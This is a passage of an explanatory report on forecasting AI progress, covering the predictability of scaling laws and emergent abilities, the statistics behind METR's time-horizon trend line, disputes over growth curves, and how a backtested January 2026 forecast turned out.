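−mean(log pass rate) = a × C^(−k).

OpenAI recorded its forecasts before training ended. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The report shows the result for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. The forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest problems.

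OpenAI used the formula only for problems that every model in the comparison had solved at least once in a large number of attempts, because very low pass rates are hard to estimate. It therefore forecast how much better GPT-4 would do on problems that much smaller models could sometimes solve. It didn't test whether the formula could predict success on problems that the smaller models never solved.

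The same report gives an example of a trend that would have misled a forecaster. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model judges whether a bet was worth taking. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that the model first sees examples in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost. It then judges a bet whose outcome doesn't match its expected value, such as a good bet that lost. Performance on this task had been getting worse as models got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

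Even when loss is predictable, a score calculated from it may not be. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues studied this in five families of models and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). On ARC Challenge, a science exam, the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of the questions. The share of such questions fell to about 40% when they divided the probability of the correct answer by the total for all the listed options, and it fell further when they marked each answer right or wrong.

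Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they also depend on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 1% and a wrong option 0.5%, with most of the rest going to text that isn't among the options. A larger model gives them 2% and 3%. The probability of the correct option has doubled, as a scaling law might have predicted, but the larger model picks the wrong one. To forecast the score, an analyst needs to forecast the probabilities of the wrong options too. Switching to a Brier score did not solve this, because it also depends on those probabilities.

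*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. Scores scaled predictably on 18 of them (39%), meaning that a simple curve relating loss to task score fit closely. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too noisily to forecast, or showed no trend.

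The 39% figure comes from one set of tasks and models, and other sets would give other figures. Small changes to an experiment can change the trend itself. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, using CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. The models trained on RedPajama seemed to improve sooner when loss was measured on text from C4, but with the same models and the same CoQA scores, those trained on C4 seemed to improve sooner when loss was measured on computer code.

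They also compared ten tasks that appeared in two separate studies, and three followed different trends in each. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell irregularly in one study but followed a clean scaling law in the other, which used a different number of answer choices. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. So a scaling law sometimes fails because of a weak experiment, even though the ability is predictable. Someone with only one series of models may be unable to tell when this has happened.

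### Emergence and the choice of metric

Wei and colleagues described emergent abilities in 2022. Their examples included arithmetic and, according to *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026), unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo objected in 2023 that all-or-nothing scoring creates many of the sudden rises, and a simple calculation supports their objection. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets credit only if every step is right. If the steps are independent and the model gets each one right with probability p, it solves the problem with probability p^20.

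| Accuracy on each step | Chance of getting all 20 steps right |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.08% |
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

As accuracy on each step rises from 90% to 99%, the success rate on whole problems rises from 12% to 82%. Someone who looked only at whole problems would see almost no improvement while accuracy on each step rose from 70% to 80%, then a rapid rise, although the model had been improving steadily.

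The same arithmetic shows why small models can seem to lack an ability entirely. At 70% accuracy per step, a researcher would need about 3,750 problems to have a 95% chance of seeing one success, and most benchmarks are smaller than that. OpenAI's formula for programming problems avoids this difficulty by using many attempts and taking logarithms. The logarithm of p^20 is 20 times the logarithm of p, so it changes as gradually as the accuracy on each step does. As that accuracy rises from 90% to 99%, the negative logarithm of the success rate falls from 2.1 to 0.2, about the same tenfold drop as the error rate per step.

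This explanation is convincing for many tasks, but it solves only part of the problem. Users often need the whole answer to be right, since a program with one bad line may not run, and in those cases the sudden rise in usefulness is real. To predict that rise from accuracy on each step, a forecaster needs to know how many steps the task takes, whether errors in different steps are independent, and whether accuracy will keep rising to 99%.

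A smooth metric is also much easier to find once the larger models exist, whereas a forecaster has to choose one in advance.

Some sudden rises remain when researchers use smoother metrics. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, scored models by the probability they gave to the correct answer and still found sudden rises on MMLU and CommonsenseQA. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, note that in Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's own analysis, 8% of the tasks with the sharpest rises in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, stayed emergent.

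### Two curves that agree at every tested size

Suppose that an ability appears only when a model's loss L falls below some threshold T. Snell and colleagues use a formula of this kind:

score = c + s × max(T − L, 0),

where c is the score from guessing and s is how fast scores rise after the threshold. As long as L is above T, the formula gives a score of c.

Suppose every model so far has a loss of 2.0 or more and scores 25% on questions with four options, which is what guessing would achieve. Three hypotheses predict these scores equally well: models start to beat chance once their loss falls below 1.9, they start below 1.6, or they never learn the task. The Bayes factor between any two of these hypotheses is therefore 1. Someone who began with odds of 1 to 4 that the threshold was 1.9 rather than 1.6 should still have those odds after testing a thousand small models with losses in this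 range. Testing one model with a loss of 1.7 could distinguish the two thresholds, because it should beat chance only if the threshold is 1.9.

The argument also applies to rising curves. If a scaling law fits every tested model perfectly, that is evidence for it over any rival that fits them badly. But the Bayes factor is 1 against a rival that predicts the same values at the tested sizes and different values at larger ones, so the perfect fit doesn't favor either.

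Failures in small models provide some evidence, because they rule out thresholds that those models have already passed. They can lower the chance that an ability will ever appear while raising the chance that it will appear in the next model. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that an ability will never appear, and divides the other 50% equally among the next ten doublings of compute. After five doublings without the ability, the chance that it will ever appear should fall from 50% to 33%, but the chance that it will appear in the sixth doubling should rise from 5% to 6.7%, because the first five have been ruled out.

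Real curves seldom agree exactly, but the difference between them can be too small to detect. Lourie, Cho and colleagues found this when they compared two versions of the transformer, the standard design for language models. "Post-norm" models rescale their internal signals after each main processing step, and "pre-norm" models do so before it. The researchers fitted loss curves to models with 4 million and 34 million parameters, then tested the curves on models with 134 million. When they allowed each design its own value of E, the curves implied that post-norm would overtake pre-norm at sizes larger than any they had tested. When they required both designs to share one value, the curves implied that pre-norm would stay ahead. Both methods forecast the loss of the 134-million-parameter models about equally well.

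E is hard to estimate because it matters most at very large sizes. When Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted the law to several independent samples of 128 training runs, the fits agreed near the data but gave widely different values of E.

Some rival curve always fits the data so far, but forecasting is still possible because the rivals need not start with equal odds. Loss curves have usually continued smoothly when developers trained larger models, so a forecaster can reasonably give a sudden break low prior odds. Extrapolations of task scores deserve less trust. Lourie, Hu and Cho found that more than half the tasks in their study did not scale predictably. This kind of evidence comes from other tasks and other series of models, where someone has already trained the larger models, and a new method for predicting emergence needs it too.

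### Signs that an ability is about to appear

One approach is to look for thresholds in a model's loss instead of its size. According to Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, Du and colleagues claimed in a 2024 paper that abilities become predictable only after the loss falls below a certain level. Models of different sizes tend to have similar abilities at the same loss, so if one family of models has already crossed a threshold, a developer can estimate when another will cross it. But the threshold for an ability that no model has shown remains unknown.

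Work from 2025 and 2026 describes the connection between loss and ability more precisely, but it has the same limitation. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found in 2025 that models with equal perplexity, another way of expressing loss, have equal abilities if they learned from the same data. This held for models that differed in size, design and settings. Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on this result, which lets a developer compare two designs by loss alone, because the design that needs less compute to reach a given loss also needs less compute to reach the abilities that come with it. The result can't show what abilities models will have at a loss that no model has reached. Lourie, Cho and colleagues acknowledge this, and they checked the rule on tasks where small models already make progress.

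Snell and colleagues found a way to get information from models that are still at chance. They fine-tuned the models, meaning that they trained them further on examples of the task. A model that fails when it merely sees a few examples in its prompt may succeed after fine-tuning. The more examples it trains on, the earlier the threshold comes, so weaker models succeed. They described this with the formula

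T(n) = k × (log n)^a + c,

where T is the threshold in loss, n is the number of training examples, and k, a and c are constants fitted to the data. They then extended the curve back to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt, which gives the threshold for a model without fine-tuning.

They tested this on four benchmarks with OpenLLaMA, an open family of models. They made the forecasts using only 3-billion-parameter versions, which scored at or near chance, and checked them against versions with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. All four forecasts were within 0.1 units of the true loss threshold, which was their standard for success.

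To see how much warning the method could give, Snell and colleagues withheld more and more of the better 3-billion-parameter versions. On MMLU, the method worked with models that had used up to 4.3 times less compute than the earliest model with the ability. The factor was 3.9 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 2.3 on CoLA, a test of grammar, and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA. If the compute of the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, a factor of 4.3 gives about eleven months' warning and a factor of 1.9 about five. Snell and colleagues contrast these results with the factor of 1,000 that OpenAI achieved for programming problems that small models could already solve.

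This backtest favored the method because all four abilities were known to appear in the larger models, so it couldn't show how often the method forecasts an ability that never appears. The researchers also compared two versions of the formula on these same four tasks. They made one forecast without knowing the answer. On APPS, a set of difficult programming problems, the LLaMA 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters solved almost none. The researchers predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 billion to 500 billion. They couldn't check this because there was no larger LLaMA 2 model.

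The APPS forecast also shows that 0.1 units of loss can be a wide margin, since going from 70 billion to 325 billion parameters corresponds to a fall in loss of only about 0.15.

Another approach is to learn the typical shape of such curves from many past training runs. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a neural network on 144 runs, each with scores on 66 tasks. The network uses the scores from the first 20% of a new run, along with detailed information about the model's loss, to forecast the remaining scores. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points. The usual method, which fits an S-shaped curve relating loss to score, had an average error of 3.56 points even though it received the true later losses. The network also did well on 13 tasks excluded from its training, and on models with up to 12 billion parameters, although it was trained only on models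 with up to 1 billion.

These results suggest that past curves help predict how new ones will continue. But a low average error does not show that the network can predict sudden rises, for the same reason that Finley's 96.6% did not show skill at forecasting tornadoes. If most scores change gradually, a forecaster can miss every jump and still have a small average error. Hu and colleagues tested only classification tasks, and they predicted each model's later scores from its own early scores, not from the scores of smaller models.

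*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) did test for false alarms. Howe trained 30 tiny language models that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a model's starting values and other random choices in training. All of them suddenly learned to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text. Before this happened, each developed a component that attends to the preceding token. Once this component reached a certain strength, Howe forecast that the ability would appear 975 training steps later, which gave advance warning equal to about 15% of the run.

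The rule gave no false alarms in 15 other models in which Howe had made the ability impossible to learn. Howe then fixed the rule before testing it on new models. The ability appeared within the forecast interval in all 10 wider models and in 9 of 10 models trained on a different artificial language.

Despite this record, the rule did not hold in general. When Howe halved the learning rate, the gap between the warning sign and the ability became 2.3 times as long. A better rule was that the ability appears at about 1.19 times the step of the warning sign. For a warning at step 5,100, the old rule predicts step 6,075 and the new one 6,069, so Howe could not have told the rules apart using models that learned at about this speed. For a warning at step 10,000, the old rule predicts step 10,975 and the new one 11,900. The new rule then succeeded on all 5 new models trained with another learning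 rate.

False alarms also depended on the training data. In a language where attending to the preceding token was useful for other reasons, the warning component appeared in all ten models that could not learn the ability. Howe removed these false alarms by also requiring an early sign of the ability itself. These experiments show that a sudden change can have measurable causes that appear beforehand. To monitor a large model this way, a developer would need to know in advance which component to look for, and nobody knows that for most dangerous abilities.

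### When the random seed decides

Zhao and colleagues found that models of the same size, trained on the same data, can differ in whether they learn an ability. In one experiment, they trained 200 small models of each size to add numbers with up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that had learned to handle the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. As size increased, the share of successful models rose gradually, but the result for a typical model jumped.

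Zhao and colleagues found the same split in larger models. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced part of each with random values, and continued training on a mix of news text and exam questions, using 80 seeds per size. When 10% of the mix was exam questions, some of the 0.5-billion-parameter models relearned how to answer in the multiple-choice format and others did not, while all the 1.5-billion-parameter models did. The two groups remained when they measured the loss on the correct answers, so right-or-wrong scoring did not create the split.

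Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found similar behavior in ordinary, unaltered language models. They studied five sizes of Pythia, an open family of models, with ten versions of each size. Some of the small models never learned to continue a simple repeated pattern, but all ten versions did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. The probability of the correct next token stayed very low and then jumped. Attention patterns determine which earlier tokens a model draws on. When the researchers gave the model the patterns it was about to learn, just before the jump, it gained most of the missing ability.

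A developer who trains only one model of each size can mistake luck for a threshold. Suppose the chance of learning an ability is 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80% at five increasing model sizes. There is a 33% chance that the four smaller models will all fail and the largest will succeed, which would look like a sharp threshold. Scaling studies usually plot a single run per size, so they could easily miss a gradual rise in the chance of learning the ability.

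This also suggests a way to get an earlier warning, which is to train many small models with different seeds. If each model of the smallest size has a 5% chance of showing the ability, training 59 of them gives a 95% chance that at least one will. The results then provide evidence, because 59 failures would be unlikely if the chance were 5% but certain if the ability were impossible at that size. But this doesn't work if the models are too small. In the addition experiment, models with a single layer never learned to handle longer numbers, whatever the seed. Training more of them would only produce more failures, which would be equally likely whether the ability was about to appear at the next size or no model would ever learn it.

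## How much data and how much choice lie behind an AI trend line?

The best-known trend line in AI forecasting plots progress against time rather than model size. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests what AI models can do, estimates the time horizon of each leading model and plots it against the model's release date. On a logarithmic scale, the points from 2019 to 2025 lie close to a straight line. METR calculated that release dates accounted for 98% of the variation, and *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) quotes that figure. However, this close fit, which tempts people to extend the line, is based on only a dozen or so models, and other reasonable choices would have given different forecast dates.

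### From task times to a doubling time

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It pays skilled engineers to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) count 228 tasks in the version METR used in early 2026. For 29% of them, METR had no usable human times and relied on an expert's estimate.

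Each AI model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. METR (2026) gives the formula in a March note on its modelling assumptions, and it simplifies to

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

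These time horizons are averages over very uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

The last step is to fit a straight line through the models:

log₂ h = a + b × (release date).

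The doubling time is 1/b. METR doesn't use release dates to estimate h, so the first curve doesn't force the horizons to grow over time.

A few dozen models, each run six or more times on each of 228 tasks, produce tens of thousands of results, but many are nearly repeats. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if the runs had been independent, a model would have succeeded every time or failed every time on about 60% of tasks, whereas the actual figure was 83%. The straight line uses only one point per model, so the original paper's line had 12 points.

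### How fast is the line rising?

The original paper found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, but more recent data show faster growth. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR then released a new version of its tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, because most of the original tasks had taken people eight hours or less (METR, 2026, February progress report). On the new version, *METR Time Horizons* finds that horizons were growing about tenfold a year (doubling every 3.6 months), compared with about threefold a year before 2024 (doubling every 7.6 months).

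A forecaster who chooses the recent years after seeing growth speed up is taking one of Gelman and Loken's forking paths, though there may be a good reason to do so. *METR Time Horizons* links the faster growth to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. If that is right, neither rate is safe to extend for many years.

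The definition of a horizon matters as much as the choice of years. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines a horizon as the length of the longest task on which a model is more reliable than METR's human testers. Horizons defined this way doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period.

Errors in the human task times affect the estimated time horizons more than their growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data in November to allow for uncertainty in those times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Multiplying every horizon by the same number moves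 the trend line up or down without changing its slope, so the growth rate stays the same. ErnestScribbler could not test for one bias that would change the slope. If METR gave harder tasks to better engineers, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and true growth would be faster than the line shows.

### Few tasks at the top of the scale

The estimates became much less certain as models began to solve most of the longest tasks. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that early in the year, METR's suite had 19 tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the length at which it would fail half the time is near or beyond the end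 of the data, so the estimate depends heavily on the fitted curve.

The table shows when the horizon would reach 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, if it grew steadily from each of these values.

| Horizon in February 2026 | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | December 2028 | July 2027 |
| 12 hours | April 2028 | March 2027 |
| 66 hours | November 2026 | June 2026 |

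This exaggerates the uncertainty somewhat, because a line through all the models depends less on the latest one. But even with the central estimate of 12 hours, the choice between two defensible growth rates moves the date by 13 months.

The 12-hour estimate was also sensitive to other choices. In its March note, METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. This could only improve the model's record, yet its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The model's occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve slope more gently, which kept it above 50% for longer. A two-parameter curve can cause the same problem with very hard tasks. METR (2026) warned in a January note on the measure's limitations that doing better on those tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon.

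Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public reduced the time-horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from the five machine-learning research tasks in RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR thought the high scores were probably genuine, but the estimate still depended heavily on those five tasks.

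The longest tasks also have the least certain lengths. METR found that about 80% of expert estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. In noisy data, the largest values tend to be overestimates, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than estimated. One rough correction lowered the horizons of the best models by about 30%, though METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere between zero and 60%.

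In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks.

Longer tasks would help, but they might not continue the same scale. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each task was for AI models and found that difficulty rose steadily with length, except between about two and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Allowing for this flat stretch improved predictions on held-out tasks by all 12 of their measures. They see no reason new, longer tasks should follow the pattern of the old ones.

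Cotra doubts that task length will mean the same thing for projects that take many weeks. A team can split a month-long project into parts, which it can't usefully do with an hour of debugging. An AI model that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might therefore make progress on much larger projects, although Cotra expects that some will still need a worker who understands the whole project.

### The November 2026 update

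METR published a new set of results on November 20, 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measuring these abilities is also becoming more difficult. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), drawing on a report in *MIT Technology Review*, says that METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and that some abilities were still improving exponentially. It attributes a four-month doubling time to METR's original plot, but the original paper's figure was seven months. Four months is close to the rate for recent models.

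The new tasks are also more open-ended. In one, models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Developers can use reinforcement learning most easily where software can check the answer, as in much of coding and mathematics, so rapid progress there may not carry over to tasks that need judgment. With the update, it is less likely that progress on checkable tasks suddenly stopped without anyone noticing. The update also makes it harder to defend a single horizon for "AI", because a model's horizon depends on the kind of task.

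### How many independent measurements are there?

METR found similar exponential growth in other subjects, though with very different horizons. These results would strongly support the trend if the measurements were independent, but a critic of METR's graph argues in a comment on the news site Transformer that they aren't. The critic says that many of the other task lengths are also guesses, that the tasks are unrealistic in similar ways, and that AI companies train their models to do well on all of these benchmarks.

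*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, an audit by Fabricio Costa, measures how much independent evidence exists. Costa collected public records on 62 AI systems up to August 12, 2026. He found training-compute estimates for 43 of them and METR horizons for 26, but only seven had both. Developers of closed models often don't disclose their compute, and none of the open models in the sample had a METR horizon. Forecasters who want to predict horizons from compute therefore have seven public data points. METR's own trend line avoids this problem because it uses release dates instead of compute.

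Of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, 52 (73%) came from METR. Costa calculates that the results were as concentrated as if they had come from 1.85 programs of equal size. METR's results share tasks, scoring rules and fitting methods, so they can also share errors, much as 50 state election forecasts share a polling error.

Costa also compared the horizons of seven models on versions 1.0 and 1.1 of METR's suite. If version 1.1 had multiplied every horizon by the same number, plotting the logarithms of the new horizons against those of the old would have given a slope of 1. The slope was 1.21, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39, so a doubling on the old version corresponds to an increase of about 2.3 times on the new one, and a doubling time of seven months becomes 5.8 months. Replacing the tasks may therefore explain some of the apparent acceleration, but even a slope of 1.39 would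 shorten the doubling time only to five months, still well above three and a half.

Costa chose the 62 systems because they were important or because he needed them for the analysis, so the audit's percentages describe that collection and not AI models in general. Seven models are too few to measure the change of scale precisely. Costa estimates that he would need about 31 to reliably detect a slope that differs from 1 by 10%. The audit also covers only public records, while developers know how much compute their own models used.

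### Exponential growth, acceleration or a plateau

In its original paper, METR compared an exponential with a straight line and with a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a fixed date. On AI models released up to March 2025, the exponential fit much better than either. METR also rejected an S-shaped curve, which rises exponentially at first and later levels off, because growth showed no sign of slowing.

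Ge and colleagues disputed this in February 2026. They fitted an S-shaped curve to 15 leading models and found that its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, was June 6, 2025. The curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

That comparison is less impressive than it looks. Ge and colleagues measured errors in the horizons themselves, while METR had fitted the logarithms. Suppose a curve gives two minutes for a model whose horizon is one minute, and 110 minutes for a model whose horizon is 120. The squared errors are 1 and 100, although the first forecast is wrong by a factor of two and the second by only 8%. A curve fitted by minimizing these squared errors will follow the newest models closely and be almost unaffected by the rest. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they also tested the curve on the same models they had used to fit it.

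The curve soon failed on new data. This kind of S-shaped curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the inflection point with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the ceiling can't have been much above four and a half hours. The newest model in the sample was GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from November 2025. METR added Claude Opus 4.5 in December, with a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6 followed at about 12 hours. The change to version 1.1 makes the comparison with Opus 4.6 inexact, and both estimates have wide margins of error, but two models above the ceiling in three months is strong evidence against that particular curve.

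Growth could still level off later. Ge and colleagues also propose a model in which a system's horizon is the product of its basic ability and its reasoning ability, each following its own S-shaped curve. They prove that the product of several such curves with different starting times can look exponential until the last one levels off. In this model, growth continues only as long as developers keep finding new methods. Anyone who extends the exponential assumes that they will. That is reasonable given how often they have so far, but a straight line on METR's chart can't show how long the trend will last.

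### The dispute over AI 2027

In April 2025, the forecasting group AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Part of its timelines model extended METR's trend, and in one version each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. A critic who writes as titotal objected that the modelers had assumed this accelerating shape and that the curve matched past horizons poorly.

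The shape matters a great deal. If the first doubling takes T months, then n doublings take

T + 0.9T + 0.9²T + … = 10T × (1 − 0.9^n).

The total time for n doublings never exceeds 10T, however large n becomes. If T is four months, the horizon becomes infinite within 40 months. A forecaster might think some dangerous ability is ten doublings away, then learn that today's horizon is a thousand times shorter than believed, which adds about ten more. With steady four-month doublings, the wait grows from 40 months to 80. With the accelerating curve, it grows only from 26 months to 35. Choosing the accelerating curve therefore largely determines the forecast date before the forecaster looks at any measurement of today's models.

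The modelers replied that such forecasts unavoidably involve judgment and that the alternatives are worse. They are right that nobody can avoid choosing a curve, since extending the exponential is also a choice. There are also serious arguments for acceleration. AI may speed up AI research, and if Cotra is right that long projects break down into shorter ones, going from a one-month horizon to two months may be easier than going from one hour to two.

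But the horizon data provide little support for the argument, so it has to persuade people on its own merits. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that several growth curves are compatible with the measurements. If so, the data should hardly change a forecaster's odds between those curves. A poor match with past data still counts against a curve, even if a good match would have counted for little. That makes titotal's complaint about past data more damaging than the complaint that the shape was assumed.

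### Benchmark horizons and real work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), the writer Ramez Naam compares benchmark horizons with OpenAI's and Google's data on how their models perform on work inside the companies. Naam finds that at an 80% success rate, benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. For the leading models on September 1, the benchmark-based horizon was 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

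The benchmark side of this comparison is an estimate, because Naam did not have METR measurements for these models. The horizons are converted from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The 80% horizon is also the less reliable of METR's two measures. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty and METR's curve describes a task of typical difficulty. If so, correcting that error alone would reduce Naam's ratio from 33 to about three.

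METR's tasks are also less messy than real work. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that software can check. METR found that models did much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. METR also compares the engineers it times to new hires who don't know the project, so a task that takes an experienced employee ten minutes might count as much longer on METR's scale.

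Another difference comes from tasks that nobody could complete as given, perhaps because a file is missing. Naam lists them among the objections to the comparison. They can have a very large effect at an 80% success rate. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 24 hours on the possible tasks, and β is 1.

| Share of tasks that are impossible | 80% horizon over all tasks |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6 hours |
| 10% | 3 hours |
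| 15% | 90 minutes |
| 19% | 18 minutes |

If more than 20% of tasks were impossible, the model would have no 80% horizon. The 50% horizon is much less sensitive: if 19% of tasks were impossible, it would fall only from 24 hours to about 15. Comparing 50% horizons would therefore be a better test of whether the benchmark overstates what models can do.

So the two horizons measure different things, and a ratio of 33 between them doesn't show that METR's measurements are wrong. But it is a good reason not to treat a 12-hour benchmark horizon as the ability to do 12 hours of an employee's work. If the ratio stayed constant, the horizon on real work would lag the benchmark horizon by about five doublings, or a year and a half at the recent rate and three years at the older one.

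Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implied, which could be more serious for the forecasts. A constant difference between the two kinds of task can't explain this, because it would lower the line without making it less steep. A changing mix of tasks could explain it, if employees gave the models harder work as the models improved. Four months at one company is also a short time to measure growth. Over that period, horizons would grow by a factor of only 1.5 if they doubled every seven months, and 2.2 if they doubled every three and a half.

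## How did dated forecasts of AI progress and dangerous capabilities turn out?

Many forecasts of AI progress have reached their target dates, and most of those that were wrong predicted slower progress than occurred. Pimpale and colleagues' forecast for January 2026 is the easiest to follow from backtest to outcome, because they published the errors of every method they compared.

### A backtested forecast for January 2026

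All six methods that Pimpale and colleagues tested start from either a model's release date or its training compute. Two convert this directly into a benchmark score. The other four first estimate the model's general ability and then convert that into a score. When the method starts from a release date, the two steps are

ability = c × (release date) + d
score = σ(e × ability + f),

where σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the score between 0 and 1, and the analyst fits c, d, e and f to past models. The researchers tried two measures of ability. One, called PC-1, is the single number that best summarizes a model's scores on many benchmarks. The other is an Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models and pick the one they prefer.

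The table gives each method's typical error for leading models in the backtest, in percentage points.

| Starting point | Straight to the score | Through Elo | Through PC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

The gap between 8.2 and 9.5 means little because the backtest had three rounds and six benchmarks, or at most 18 combinations. If errors on different benchmarks in the same round had a correlation of 0.5, those 18 would provide about as much information as five independent tests. Some rounds also covered only two months, while the forecasts extended eleven months ahead.

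For the live forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues used the second-best method, which starts from release date and goes through Elo. Almost all leading models had Elo ratings, but many lacked the benchmark scores that PC-1 requires. Having the data is a better reason to choose a method than a slightly smaller error. But Elo gave the worst of the six results when combined with training compute, so its good result with release dates may have been partly luck.

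The six benchmarks in the backtest mostly consist of questions, such as science and mathematics problems, whereas the forecasts were for agents that work through a task in many steps on a computer. Besides SWE-Bench Verified, the forecasts covered Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions, and RE-Bench, where a score of 1 matches human experts in machine-learning research.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists the best scores that models had reached by the end of 2025.

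| Benchmark | Best score when 2025 began | Forecast, simple set-up | Forecast, best set-ups | Best score by end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 71.7% | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 0.73 | none | 1.13 |

The forecast for SWE-Bench Verified was six points too high, within the method's typical error in the backtest, and the forecast for Cybench was 16 points too low. The RE-Bench forecast was 0.40 too low, about a quarter of the maximum score of 1.67 that Pimpale and colleagues assumed. The RE-Bench comparison is somewhat unfair, because their forecast was only for models that nobody had put much effort into optimizing, and the score of 1.13 covers five of the seven tasks. They had also warned that their forecasts might be too low, because most of their data came from models that did little reasoning before answering.

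Even so, the method did better than a forecast of no change, which would have been off by 9 points on SWE-Bench Verified, 47 on Cybench and 0.52 on RE-Bench. The backtest correctly showed that release dates help predict scores, but it underestimated the likely error on new kinds of task.

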